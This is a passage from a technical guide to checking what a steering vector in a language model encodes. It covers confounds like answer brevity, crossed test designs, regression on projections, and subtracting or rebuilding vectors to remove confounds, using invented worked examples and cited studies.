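| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 20 (80%) | 2 (8%) | 3 (12%) |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) | 6 (18%) | 0 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 4 (14%) | 11 (38%) | 14 (48%) |

These samples are small, and Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that the paper gives no confidence intervals. If the sets are independent, standard 95% intervals are roughly 61–91% for neurons, 66–91% for random directions and 6–31% for random sentences. Top-activating sentences clearly have more in common than random ones, but the data provide no evidence that neurons are more interpretable than random directions.

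The disagreements in the last row matter because someone reading examples alone would find a pattern in about a third of random sets. Across the 29 random sets, the annotators made 58 separate judgements and reported a pattern in 19 of those judgements.

Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest three causes of the illusion. The four corpora occupy separate regions of BERT's activation space, so the sentences furthest along a given direction differ between corpora. Sentences with similar meanings also lie close together, so those furthest along any direction tend to resemble one another. And people readily see patterns, even where there are none. A few unusual sentences also kept reappearing among the top examples. In the Quora data, the 1% of sentences furthest from the rest filled 48% of all top-ten places, but the illusion persisted after they were removed. Differences in norm did not explain the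 illusion, since scaling the activations to equal length left the top sentences largely the same.

### Can a steering vector mislead in the same way?

A steering vector is not a random direction, and BERT's final layer differs from the middle layers of a modern chat model. But a vector that mixes two attributes can appear to change its meaning between corpora even if the attributes add perfectly. Suppose the attributes occur independently and there is no noise. If attribute k has weight w_k in the vector and occurs in a fraction p_k of the texts, its correlation with the projection is

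w_k √(p_k(1 − p_k)) / √( Σ w_j² p_j(1 − p_j) )

where the sum runs over all the attributes j in the vector. An attribute explains more of the ranking when it varies more within the corpus. The table applies this to the vector 0.8 u_example + 0.6 u_short in two invented corpora.

| Corpus | Contain a working example | Are short | Correlation with examples | Correlation with brevity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
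| Programming forum | 50% | 40% | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| General chat | 5% | 40% | 0.51 | 0.86 |

The top-activating texts from the forum suggest that the vector mainly encodes examples, while those from the chat logs suggest that it mainly encodes brevity. A corpus of novels would contain no code, so only brevity could show up there.

De Schamphelaere and colleagues tested how well top-activating texts identify real steering vectors. They built difference-in-means vectors for concepts from the AxBench benchmark and, for each vector, retrieved the eight closest windows from 10 million tokens of English web text. A language model judge then used these windows to choose the concept from ten candidates. It chose correctly for 61.4% of the 334 text concepts but only 21.1% of the 128 code concepts, compared with 10% for random guessing on either set. When the judge saw eight labelled examples of the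 concept instead, it scored 99.4% and 82.8%. Most of the errors therefore came from the retrieved windows rather than the judge.

The result on code was probably poor because the web text contained too little code. In a separate test, De Schamphelaere and colleagues searched for the closest match to activations taken from Python files. The best match had an average cosine of 0.67 in a Python corpus but 0.45 in the English one. Doubling the English corpus raised the average cosine for English targets by only about 0.025. A builder with a code specification should therefore add code before adding more web text.

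The vectors may also be part of the problem. All concepts of the same genre (text, code or maths) shared one set of negative examples, and vectors for different concepts in a genre had a median cosine similarity of 0.73. The windows may have reflected what those vectors had in common instead of the individual concept. If so, the search correctly found a confound, but the test counted this as a failure.

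When a corpus lacks relevant material, generated text can help. De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained a model to write text that strongly activates a given direction, and its texts were enough to identify 95.8% of the text concepts and 69.5% of the code concepts. However, generated texts are less varied than corpus texts, so they are better used alongside a corpus than in place of one. For sparse autoencoder features, descriptions based on generated texts covered 38% of held-out activating passages, compared with 71% for descriptions based on corpus windows.

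### Controls for reading the examples

The builder should rank each corpus separately, because one corpus can take all the top places in a combined ranking. A property that distinguishes high from low texts in every corpus where it varies is a better candidate than one that does so in a single corpus. Counts can support what the builder finds by reading. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted sentences into five groups by projection and counted how often common words appeared in each. Within any one corpus, 23% to 30% of neuron–word pairs showed a steady rise or fall in word frequency across the groups, against 1.7% expected by chance, but under 2% did so in all four corpora. A script can count code blocks, greetings or any other feature it can detect in the same way.

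The top-activating examples for random directions show how much of a pattern the corpus would produce for any vector. For a stricter control, the builder swaps the positive and negative labels in a randomly chosen half of the contrast pairs and recomputes the vector. The behaviour and any consistent confounds then largely cancel, leaving a direction determined by incidental differences between the same texts. If the real vector's examples are no easier to describe than those of such controls, the description is little evidence of what the vector encodes. Being easier to describe shows only that the vector encodes something systematic, which could still be a confound.

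Annotators should not know the specification, the vector's name or which lists are controls. Someone looking for working examples will count a shell command as a success and may not notice that it is short. At least two people should read each list, because a single annotator often found patterns in random sentences.

A language model can also do the reading. *Beyond Top Words* (2026) includes a prompt that has the model list properties shared by the highest texts, check them against typical activating texts, and rule out any that also appear in texts with zero activation. Projections onto a steering vector are rarely exactly zero, so the comparison texts have to come from the middle and low end of the range, and the model should compare how often a property occurs instead of ruling it out after one appearance. The prompt also has the model report only the most prominent property, but a builder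 looking for confounds needs all the plausible ones.

Finally, the written description has to predict the projections of texts that the annotators have not seen. Checking it only against top texts can miss a description that is too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that responds to pets. "Animal" fits every image that activates the neuron, so it scores as well as "pet", even though the neuron does not respond to bears or flamingos. Similarly, "technical writing" could fit every top text for the code vector. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scoring methods by randomly adding or removing concept labels to see whether the score dropped. Five methods passed, including correlation. Scoring only highly activating inputs failed, as did comparing the average activation with and without the concept.

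For the code vector, a new annotator could read only the description and rate how well 200 fresh texts from each corpus fit it. The builder then correlates the ratings with the projections. The texts should be a random sample, because Oikarinen and colleagues found that mixing top-activating texts with random ones biases the score. The builder should test several rival descriptions the same way, including "contains a working example", "is short" and "sounds brisk".

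The control vectors need this test too, because a high score can reflect how easy the texts are to describe. Shi and colleagues report an automated version in which a language model uses written descriptions to predict when autoencoder features activate. Descriptions for a trained autoencoder scored 0.90, but those for one whose directions stayed at their random starting values scored 0.87. If 19 control vectors are put through the same procedure as the real vector, the real vector's description has a 1 in 20 probability of outscoring all of theirs by chance.

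### Does the model use the direction?

Top-activating examples are useful for suggesting confounds that nobody listed. For example, the code vector might favour replies without greetings, or replies to users who pasted an error message, and neither is among the four original exclusions. Failing to find a confound is weaker evidence, because a property that hardly varies in the corpus cannot affect the ranking, even if the vector encodes it.

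The examples also cannot show that the model uses the direction when it writes. They show which texts produce activations far along the vector, but steering depends on what later layers do with such an activation. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) found that autoencoder features whose activations best matched their apparent meaning were relatively ineffective for steering, even when they looked relevant. Features chosen for their effect on the output worked much better. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) selected directions by the strength of a statistical association and then steered with them. The association was typically 130 to 400 times as large as the steering effect, and the two had opposite signs in 21% to 50% of cases.

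Both results concern autoencoder features, which may behave differently from vectors built for one behaviour. Sofroniew and colleagues found much closer agreement for 35 of their emotion vectors. The correlation between a vector's projection and the model's preferences among activities predicted how far steering with that vector would shift those preferences (r = 0.85). Terse replies among the code vector's top-activating examples are a reason to examine length in the held-out responses, but whether steering will shorten the model's answers still has to be tested.

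## Do held-out responses project as the specification predicts?

Some of the code vector's top-activating examples were terse replies, so the vector might encode brevity. A corpus is poorly suited to testing this because short answers and working examples may occur together more often than chance would predict. The builder can instead assemble held-out responses in which length and the presence of a working example vary independently.

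If the specification asks for working examples and excludes brevity, responses with a working example should project higher than those without, and short responses should project about as high as long ones. It is best to write these predictions down before computing any projections, because almost any pattern is easy to explain afterwards.

### Crossing the behaviour with each confound

A crossed design pairs every version of the behaviour with every version of the confound. For the code specification, each question gets four responses: a short working example, a long working example, a short explanation and a long explanation. The contrast data consisted mostly of short examples and long explanations, so the long examples and short explanations are the informative ones. A model will usually write them on request, but the builder should vary the wording of these requests so that no single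 instruction becomes a new confound.

Conflicting cases can also come from a model's ordinary output. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, asked whether directions built from correct and incorrect answers track correctness or the model's own opinion of its answer. The two usually agree. Lu had four models answer each question eight times, on maths problems and on questions about film actors, and kept the questions that received both right and wrong answers. Each model then judged one of its right answers and one of its wrong answers to each question. The confident judgements included 249 to 2,146 conflicts per model and subject, in which the model rejected a correct answer or endorsed a wrong one. Such a sample shows what a direction responds to, but it is weak evidence of how often conflicts occur in normal use.

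Fully crossing the behaviour with four confounds gives 32 cells. Sixteen are enough to estimate the five separate effects if the builder chooses them so that any two properties occur in all four combinations equally often. Some cells are hard to fill. For example, to separate code formatting from working code, the builder needs pseudocode in a code block and a working one-line command inside a sentence.

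### Labelling from the specification

A model asked for a short explanation may include a code snippet anyway, so the cell a response was meant to fill is not a reliable label. The judge should see the specification, the question and the response, but not the projection, the vector's name or the intended cell. A script can measure length and run the code, and keeping these checks out of the judge's rubric makes it less likely that an impression of one property will affect the score for another.

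A judge can still share the vector's confound. If it gives concise answers higher scores, those scores partly measure brevity and will agree with a vector that encodes brevity instead of the specified behaviour. The crossed responses can be used to check for this directly, because short and long examples should receive similar scores when they all run and answer the question. The builder should also record where two judges disagree, because the specification may be unclear about those cases.

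### One projection per response

The builder runs each question and response through the unsteered model, averages the activations over the response's tokens, and projects that average onto the vector. Averaging within each response first keeps long responses from dominating their cell's average. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (Chen, Siu and colleagues, 2026) averages within each multi-step transcript before combining transcripts, for the same reason.

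The token positions used here should match those used to build the vector, which these steps assume was built from averaged activations. The choice of positions can change the result. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) found that in all three of their models, the last token's projection separated true from false answers, and positive from negative reviews, better than the largest projection in the text.

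Averaging over tokens can also make shorter responses project higher when the vector does not encode brevity. Suppose code tokens project at 1 and prose tokens at 0 (invented numbers). Sixty tokens of code with 20 of prose average 0.75, but the same code with 240 tokens of prose averages 0.2. This length effect would appear among examples but not among explanations, which contain no code to dilute, so comparing the two reveals it. Averaging over the code tokens separately would determine whether dilution is the cause.

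Centring subtracts a fixed reference activation from every response, which only moves the zero point of the projections. The midpoint between the positive and negative training means is a convenient reference, because a response above zero is then nearer to the positive mean along the vector. The reference should come from the training data, as in Lu's study, so that the zero point doesn't depend on which held-out responses the builder collected.

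The training and held-out data should also have no questions in common. Responses to one question share its subject and vocabulary, so a vector fitted on some of them has an advantage on the rest. Lu divided the questions into five groups, keeping all responses to a question together, and scored each group with directions fitted on the other four.

### The two-by-two case

Leaving the baseline aside, the four kinds of response have these average projections onto the earlier vector, v = 0.8 u_example + 0.6 u_short:

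| | Short | Long | Effect of brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Working example** | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| **Explanation** | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| **Effect of an example** | 0.8 | 0.8 | |

A builder who compares only short examples with long explanations sees average projections of 1.4 and 0. If individual projections vary around their group's average with a standard deviation of 0.3, a random short example would outrank a random long explanation more than 99.9% of the time, and the test would seem almost perfectly successful. But a random long example would outrank a random short explanation only 68% of the time.

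Pooling all four cells hides the problem almost as much. The probability of correct ranking, called the AUROC, is 0.5 at chance and 1 when the ranking is perfect. Over all examples and all explanations it would be 0.91, which many builders would accept. The averages in the table are more informative because they separate the two effects. A working example raises the projection by 0.8 whatever the response's length, and a short response projects 0.6 higher than a long one, with or without an example.

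Short examples and long explanations differ by the sum of the two effects, 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4. Long examples and short explanations differ by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. Both comparisons are needed to separate the effects. Adding the two differences and halving the result gives the effect of an example, 0.8, and subtracting the second from the first and halving gives the effect of brevity, 0.6.

Lu derives the same result for directions. Subtracting wrong answers that the model rejected from correct ones that it endorsed gives a correctness direction plus a self-judgement direction. The self-judgement part mattered more. Lu built a direction from correctness labels alone in one subject and applied it in the other, where it tended to rank wrong answers that the model endorsed above correct answers that it rejected. This happened in all eight combinations of model and subject, with an AUROC between 0.57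 and 0.87 for ranking the endorsed wrong answers higher.

Lu also isolated a correctness direction by averaging over self-judgement, but even this had an AUROC of only 0.17 to 0.44 for correctness on the conflicting answers in the other subject. The direction could still have been sensitive to correctness, because every correct answer in the conflicting set is also a rejected one, so the AUROC reflects the difference between the two effects. A regression on all four kinds of answer also showed that both directions responded more to self-judgement than to correctness.

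A brevity effect above zero can come from unbalanced data, but it can also arise because the model's own directions for examples and brevity overlap. Comparing the vector with a second one built from contrast pairs of matched length helps distinguish these causes. If the second vector's brevity effect is almost as large, rebalancing the data won't remove much of the first vector's effect.

### Regression with several confounds

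Real responses don't fall neatly into "short" and "long", and several properties vary at once. Regression handles this by fitting

projection = a_q + b × judge score + c × log₂(length) + d × code block + e × judge score × log₂(length) + error

where a_q is a separate constant for each question. If the judge's score runs from 0 to 1, b is the change in projection from failing the specification to meeting it. With base-2 logarithms, c is the change when the length doubles, so a brevity component makes it negative. The coefficient e shows whether length matters more for examples than for explanations, as it would if long prose diluted the code. The builder should subtract the average from the judge score and the log length before fitting. Otherwise, b refers to a response one token long.

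The question constants absorb whatever all responses to a question have in common, including its topic. This keeps these shared features out of b and c, but the regression then cannot estimate a topic effect. To estimate one, the builder has to compare the constants of questions on different topics, such as library functions and design.

The specification predicts a clearly positive b and coefficients near zero for every property it excludes. It makes no prediction about properties it doesn't mention, so a large coefficient on one of them is a reason to ask the author what they intended.

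The crossed design is still needed with regression. If judge score and length had a correlation of 0.9, the interval for each coefficient would be about 2.3 times as wide as with no correlation. Label errors also distort the estimates more when properties are correlated. With balanced cells, mislabelling 10% of responses at random shrinks an example effect of 0.8 to 0.64. If examples are mostly short, part of the lost effect shows up as an effect of brevity. All the properties should enter the regression together, because adjusting the projections for length before comparing examples with explanations removes any part of the example effect that is correlated with length.

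The four responses to each question are not independent, so the intervals have to account for this grouping. A bootstrap does this by repeatedly resampling questions with replacement, keeping each question's responses together, and refitting the regression. With 100 questions and the standard deviation of 0.3 used above, the example effect would have a 95% interval of about ±0.06. Ignoring the grouping matters most for properties that vary only between questions, such as topic. If responses to the same question had a correlation of 0.5, the correct interval for a topic effect would be about 1.6 times as wide as one that treats all 400 responses as independent.

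Which uncertainty the interval describes depends on what the builder resamples. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) resamples experimental conditions rather than questionnaire items, because resampling items measures how well they agree with one another, even if a vector shifts the total by the same amount every time. For the code vector, resampling the held-out questions while keeping the vector fixed shows how much the result depends on those questions. To include uncertainty about the vector, the builder also has to resample the training questions and rebuild the vector each time, as Lu did for the main transfer results.

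### Reading the misses

The average effects do not explain individual failures, so the builder should read the responses where judge and projection disagree. There are two lists: responses that meet the specification but project low, and responses that fail it but project high. These invented cases from the code data show how different the explanations can be:

| Response | Judge's label | Projection | Likely explanation |
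|---|---|---|---|
| Complete 80-line program | Meets | 0.7 | The vector encodes brevity |
| Explanation quoting a broken script as something to avoid | Meets | 0.1 | Bad label: the judge saw code and assumed that it worked |
| Working example followed by four paragraphs of commentary | Meets | 0.5 | "Rather than explanations" leaves this case open |
| "Yes, since version 3.9" | Fails | 0.7 | The vector encodes brevity |
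| Working one-line command inside a sentence | Fails | 1.3 | Bad label: the judge looked for a code block |
| Configuration file that solves the problem | Fails | 1.2 | The specification doesn't say whether configuration counts as a working example |

Some labels could realistically be wrong. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) found that a language model judge gave a concept score of 0 to several texts whose topic matched the requested concept or was closely related to it. In a small trial, students also tended to rate some texts more generously than the judge did.

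Relabelling only the misses, where the label and projection disagree, is biased. Every correction would bring the labels closer to the projections, while equally bad labels among the agreements would go uncorrected. The builder should mix the misses with an equal number of agreements and give them to new judges who can't see the projections. If the new judges change labels equally often in both groups, bad labels do not explain the misses.

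The regression helps find unlisted confounds. A response's residual is the part of its projection that the judge score and the known properties do not account for. The 80-line program has a low projection but an ordinary residual once the regression includes length. If the responses with the largest positive residuals all omit a greeting, the builder can measure that property on fresh responses. The undecided cases should go into a separate file for the specification's author, since labelling them to suit the vector would make the vector define the behaviour.

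### Projections as measurements of behaviour

Two studies from 2026 show how projections can look odd or misleading. Chen and colleagues wanted to stop models from calling tools unnecessarily. Their models wrote each step under a heading such as "Reasoning", "Code" or "Search". They recorded activations at the marker that opens each heading in 60 transcripts written by GPT-4o, then subtracted the average for tool headings from the average for reasoning headings. Adding this vector reduced tool use on maths problems in all five models, from 1.55–3.90 calls per question to 0.13–0.82.

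Chen and colleagues then measured the cosine between this vector and activations from unsteered runs. If the vector encoded a single tool-use property, tool steps should have formed one cluster on the negative side. Reasoning steps clustered near zero. Tool steps were negative on the whole but widely spread, often with two peaks, and many were positive.

Their explanation is that tools exist only in the prompt, so nothing would lead the model to represent all tool calls in one consistent direction. Other explanations are possible. Projections near zero for reasoning steps mean little by themselves, since the activations were apparently not centred. The two peaks might come from a second property of tool steps, such as whether a call is the first or a repeat, and separating the steps by that property would test this. The vector also came from GPT-4o's transcripts, which may differ from the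 ones the models produced themselves. Whatever the cause, a vector can strongly affect behaviour even when its projections don't form the expected pattern.

Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, used projections to measure the Big Five personality traits. For each trait, they prompted a model to express it, to avoid it and to answer neutrally, and averaged the activations over the responses. A judge scored the expressing and avoiding responses from 0 to 100. The neutral score then comes from the neutral average's position between the other two:

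w = ((h_neutral − h_avoid) · (h_express − h_avoid)) / |h_express − h_avoid|²

score = s_avoid + w × (s_express − s_avoid)

where h is an average activation, s is an average judge score, and w is limited to between 0 and 1. Ma and colleagues tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. To measure stability, they used ten sets of questions and ten rewordings of the instructions.

Their scores varied less than questionnaire answers or direct judge ratings for every trait and model. For Qwen 2.5 7B's extraversion, the standard deviation across question sets was 2.5 points, compared with 15.3 for direct ratings. For the same model's agreeableness, the two methods were almost equally stable, at 0.68 and 0.69.

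The methods also gave different results. Llama 3 8B's neuroticism was 32 by projection and 12 by direct rating, and its conscientiousness was 87 and 98 respectively. Ma and colleagues claim lower variance rather than correct absolute values, and they acknowledge that the neutral responses may not lie on the line between the two extremes.

A confound can make such a measurement stable but wrong. In the invented code data, 90% of positives and 10% of negatives contain working examples, while 80% of positives and 20% of negatives are short. If the model, under a neutral prompt, gives working examples 50% of the time but short answers only 10% of the time, the formula gives w = 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.26. The estimated share of answers with a working example is then 10% + 0.26 × 80%, or about 31%, although the true share is 50%. Repeating the measurement with other questions would give about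 31% again if the length of the model's answers didn't change.

### Does reading a behaviour well mean steering it well?

The main objection to relying on projections, as with top-activating examples, is that a vector that detects a concept well may steer poorly. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested detection and steering separately on two Gemma 2 models. A probe here is a classifier trained to recognise the concept from activations. The steering score runs from 0 to 2 and combines a judge's ratings for including the concept, following the instruction and writing fluently.

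| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The difference in means and the probe were almost equally good at detection, but the difference in means scored more than twice as high for steering. Both steered far worse than a prompt.

Later studies with tighter controls found the same separation. In Chen and colleagues' study of Llama 3.1 70B, a probe distinguished code headings from reasoning headings perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000, while the difference in means scored 0.945. Steering with the probe left an average of 1.24 tool calls per maths problem, steering with the difference in means left 0.24, and steering with a random direction of the same length left 1.68.

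Sadeghi and Becker examined a family of directions between these two kinds, running from the difference in means to a direction that corrects for how much activations vary within each class. They compared steering effects at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally. In all six combinations of three models and two concepts, the best direction for detection was closer to the corrected end than the best direction for steering was. For truthfulness, the best detector had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference in means, but for sentiment it steered about as well.

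A small example shows why the two aims conflict. Suppose a behaviour raises the first coordinate of an activation by 1 and leaves the second unchanged. Within each class, both coordinates have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The difference in means is (1, 0), which gives an AUROC of 0.76. The best linear detector points along (1, −0.8) and reaches 0.88, because subtracting part of the second coordinate cancels noise in the first. This helps with reading the behaviour, but steering along the same direction also lowers the second coordinate, which the behaviour doesn't change.

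The effects in the two-by-two table are a better guide than the AUROC, because the AUROC depends on how much responses vary within each cell, and a builder can raise it by choosing a direction that cancels noise. The average effects measure how far the vector points towards examples and towards brevity. A low AUROC is not a reason to discard a vector. In Sadeghi and Becker's data, the difference in means had an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.89 and was still the better direction for steering truthfulness.

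Detection may still be relevant to steering. Jørgensen and Hansen revisited AxBench because its sparse autoencoder features had steered poorly. They chose features whose activations best matched users' tags on forum posts. These features steered nearly as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, but less well than prompting. Most of the improvement remained without a filter that selected features for their effect on the output. This conflicts with the earlier finding that features whose activations matched their apparent meaning steered relatively poorly.

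Results are also mixed on whether class separation predicts steering success. Braun and colleagues found that datasets with better-separated positives and negatives were easier to steer, but *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), which covers 50 behaviours, found that separation did not predict success. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), which tested 24 groups of concepts, offers a possible reason. A model can represent a concept clearly in a direction that has little influence on its choice of the next word, so adding the vector does nothing. If the code vector had this problem, its example effect of 0.8 on held-out responses would be real, but the steered model would give no more working examples than before.

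## What changes when a suspected confound is removed?

On held-out responses, short answers projected 0.6 higher on the code vector than long ones, whether or not they contained a working example. The builder can remove this brevity component by rebuilding the contrast pairs so that length no longer differs, or by subtracting a brevity direction from the finished vector. Rebuilding takes more work, but subtraction relies on stronger assumptions, and the two can give different vectors even when both work as intended. The builder can then steer with the original and revised vectors to test whether the brevity component affected the model's behaviour. All numbers in the code-vector example are again invented.

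### Rebuilding the pairs

The builder matches length by pairing short working examples with short explanations, and long examples with long explanations. Brevity is then equally common on both sides, so its weight in the vector falls from 0.6 to zero, while the weight of examples stays at 0.8. The builder doesn't need to know which direction represents brevity, or whether a single such direction exists.

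The builder can sometimes control for length without collecting new responses. In a set of 500 pairs with the earlier frequencies, 400 positives and 100 negatives are short. The builder can subtract the mean of the short negatives from the mean of the short positives, do the same for the long responses, and average the two differences. This makes the estimate noisier, because the 100 long positives now make up half of the positive average. If all responses are equally noisy and independent, the result is about as noisy as one from 320 ordinary pairs. This method also breaks up the pairs, so the subject of the question no longer cancels automatically.

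Matching can introduce a new confound. A model asked for long working examples may lengthen them with commentary, so the positives contain explanations that the specification rules out. The builder therefore has to score the rebuilt responses again for every listed property, though any property that nobody listed stays unmatched.

### Subtracting the confound's direction

If u is a confound direction of length one, the cleaned vector is

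v′ = v − (v · u)u

The subtraction removes the part of v that lies along u, leaving a vector orthogonal to u. For example, suppose v = 0.8 u_example + 0.6 u_short, where u_example and u_short are orthogonal unit vectors. Then v · u_short = 0.6, so subtracting 0.6 u_short leaves 0.8 u_example.

The cleaned vector has length 0.8 rather than 1, so with the same coefficient α it pushes activations less far, and a drop in side effects might come only from the weaker push. The builder should therefore rescale it to the original length before comparing effects. The rescaled vector pushes 1 unit towards examples, compared with 0.8 for the original. The unscaled version is also worth testing, because it pushes towards examples as hard as the original and differs only in lacking the brevity component.

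The steering vector and the brevity direction have to come from the same layer. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* compared steering vectors with their counterparts from other layers. The absolute cosine similarity was about 0.5 for vectors two layers apart and close to chance for vectors eight layers apart. A brevity direction from a distant layer would therefore remove almost nothing from the steering vector.

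Several confounds need more care when their directions are correlated. Suppose v contains 0.6 of brevity and no briskness, but the brevity and briskness directions have a cosine of 0.6. The dot product of v with the briskness direction is then 0.36, purely because of the overlap. Subtracting both components separately would remove the overlap twice, and the result would push away from briskness by 0.36 and away from brevity by about 0.22. To avoid this, the builder first orthonormalises the confound directions, which means replacing them with directions q₁, q₂ and so on that span the same space, have length one and are orthogonal to one another. The formula becomes

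v′ = v − Σ (v · q_i) q_i

Here q₁ is the brevity direction, and q₂ is the part of briskness that brevity doesn't account for. The dot product of v with q₂ is zero, so there is nothing more to subtract.

The edits so far change only the steering vector. One can also subtract the same directions from the model's activations at every layer and token, but the result is harder to interpret. When *Representational Control* did this with twelve suspected shortcut directions, steering then had almost no effect on questionnaire answers, but the unsteered answers changed too. Those directions may have been necessary for producing any answer in the required format.

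### When the target and the confound overlap

Subtracting the confound recovers the target exactly only if the two are orthogonal. Suppose u_example and u_short have a cosine of 0.5. Even if a vector pointed exactly along u_example, removing its u_short component would leave u_example − 0.5 u_short, which has √(1 − 0.25), or about 87%, of the original length. Rescaling restores the length but not the direction, and no vector orthogonal to u_short can have a cosine above 0.87 with u_example.

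With this overlap, the two remedies give different results for the vector 0.8 u_example + 0.6 u_short:

| Vector | Cosine with examples | Cosine with brevity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Brevity subtracted | 0.87 | 0 |
| Pairs rebuilt with matched length | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Subtraction makes the vector slightly less aligned with the target. The cleaned vector is 0.8 u_example − 0.4 u_short, which the builder would also get from data whose positives were short less often than its negatives. Steering with it might leave answer length unchanged or make answers longer, depending on how later layers process brevity. Rebuilding the vector removes only the brevity that came from unbalanced data and keeps the overlap between the model's representations of examples and brevity.

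### What does the estimated direction contain?

The builder has only an estimate of u_short, and the contrast data are a poor source for it. Suppose the builder subtracts the mean of all long responses in the original data from the mean of all short ones. If length and examples are unrelated within the positives and within the negatives, 74% of the short responses contain a working example, compared with 26% of the long ones. The estimate is then proportional to u_short + 0.48 u_example. If the true directions are orthogonal, subtracting v's component along the estimate leaves 0.42 u_example − 0.20 u_short. This removes nearly half of the u_example component and makes the vector push towards longer answers.

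A better estimate comes from texts that differ in length but not in the behaviour, such as short and long explanations of the same point. The builder can make a second estimate from short and long working examples. If the two estimates differ, a single subtraction will not remove brevity in both situations.

*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (Kuli, 2026) describes a case in which the removed direction contained the target. Kuli steered Moshi, a speech model that listens and talks at the same time, towards four emotions. The vectors for anger, happiness and surprise were similar. When Kuli steered towards anger or surprise, an automatic classifier gave happiness a higher average probability than the requested emotion. Kuli computed the main direction shared by all four vectors, subtracted different fractions of each vector's component along it, and rescaled each result to length one.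 The table gives the classifier's average probability for the requested emotion.

| Shared component kept | Anger | Happiness | Sadness | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.184 | 0.503 | 0.647 | 0.139 |
| 50% | 0.288 | 0.510 | 0.644 | 0.044 |
| 25% | 0.119 | 0.534 | 0.658 | 0.043 |
| 0% | 0.016 | 0.205 | 0.701 | 0.031 |

Removing the shared direction completely almost eliminated anger, so that direction must have carried much of what makes the voice sound angry. Removing half of it raised the anger score and lowered the word error rate from 32.2% to 22.6%. No setting helped surprise. Sadness had a cosine of only 0.245 with the shared direction at one of the steered layers and changed little, which suggests that the subtraction itself did no general damage.

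The other three vectors had cosines of 0.89 to 0.94 with the shared direction at that layer. Fully removing that direction from a vector with a cosine of 0.9 leaves 44% of its length, and rescaling it to its original length then magnifies what remains, including estimation noise, 2.3 times. Full removal also did not make anger and happiness independent, since the cosine between their vectors went from 0.69 to −0.56. The improvement at 50% removal is encouraging but provisional, because it is the best of four settings tested on the same 240 sentences and no human listeners rated the speech.

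Similar caution applies to *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (2026), which treats the main directions of variation among centred emotion differences as task content and projects them out. Some of those directions may encode emotion if its strength varies a lot between tasks. Ye and colleagues deliberately removed a component they expected to be useful. They estimated it at the boundary between prompt and answer and subtracted it from vectors built from answers, which consistently weakened steering. Removing a large component can therefore make a vector look purer while removing the part that made it effective.

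### Does removal help in practice?

The clearest success comes from a deliberately introduced confound. Xenos and colleagues skewed the training data for ten AxBench concepts towards one topic group, then repaired the resulting vectors in two ways.

| Training data | Repair | Steering score (0 to 2) | Cosine with topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural topic mix | None | 0.565 | Not given |
| Skewed | None | 0.306 | 0.849 |
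| Skewed | Topic direction subtracted, using topic labels | 0.583 | 0 by construction |
| Skewed | Contrastive projection, without topic labels | 0.543 | 0.071 |

Subtracting the labelled topic direction recovered all of the lost score. It scored 0.018 higher than the natural mix, but over ten concepts and without intervals, that difference is too small to show that subtraction works better than improving the data. Xenos and colleagues scaled every vector to the same length, so the comparison is fair even though subtraction removed almost half of the skewed vector's length.

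Contrastive projection needs labelled examples of other concepts instead of topic labels. For each concept, it computes a matrix S that measures how far the activations spread from a common centre in every direction. It then forms

A = S_target − r × (average S of the other concepts)

where r sets the size of the penalty. The method keeps the k directions with the largest values of A (its leading eigenvectors) and projects the steering vector onto them. Topic varies within the other concepts too, so the penalty suppresses it. This recovered about 86% of the gap between the unrepaired vector and the one repaired with labels.

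The penalty works only for confounds that also vary among the comparison concepts. If every comparison set for the code vector consisted of long answers, brevity would barely vary there and could remain after the projection. The method also needs tuning. In the main AxBench experiments, using the same k and r for all concepts lowered scores by 0.14 to 0.19 points compared with choosing them separately.

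In *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026) tested the removal of a suspected confound that they had not planted themselves. They wanted a small reasoning model to spend less time checking itself. They started with a vector for the difference between paragraphs containing words such as "wait" or "verify" and paragraphs of routine calculation. Models tend to check themselves at difficult points, so this vector could also contain information about the question.

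To remove it, they ran 100 maths questions through the model without any answers and averaged the activations for each question. They then found the four orthogonal directions along which these averages varied most, and subtracted the vector's components along them. This content-subspace projection has an advantage over using directions from the steering data, because the questions contain no checking behaviour. It still relies on the assumption that the direction for checking barely overlaps with the directions for content.

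Projection changed accuracy only slightly. With a limit of 1,024 tokens per answer, accuracy on 500 maths questions was 18.2% without steering, 42.6% with the original vector and 44.2% after projection, a difference of eight questions between the last two. At half the strength, projection lowered accuracy from 34.8% to 34.2%, and at a fifth of the strength from 25.8% to 25.6%. The ablation therefore gives little evidence that the projection helped by itself.

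Improving the data had a larger effect. Zhuang and colleagues restarted generation ten times from just before each of 541 detected paragraphs, and kept the 36 where the model began checking or changed approach in at least eight of the ten runs. This raised accuracy to 49.6%, and adding the projection raised it to 50.4%. Random subsets of 36 paragraphs averaged 42.5%, so the gain came from which paragraphs they kept rather than from the smaller number.

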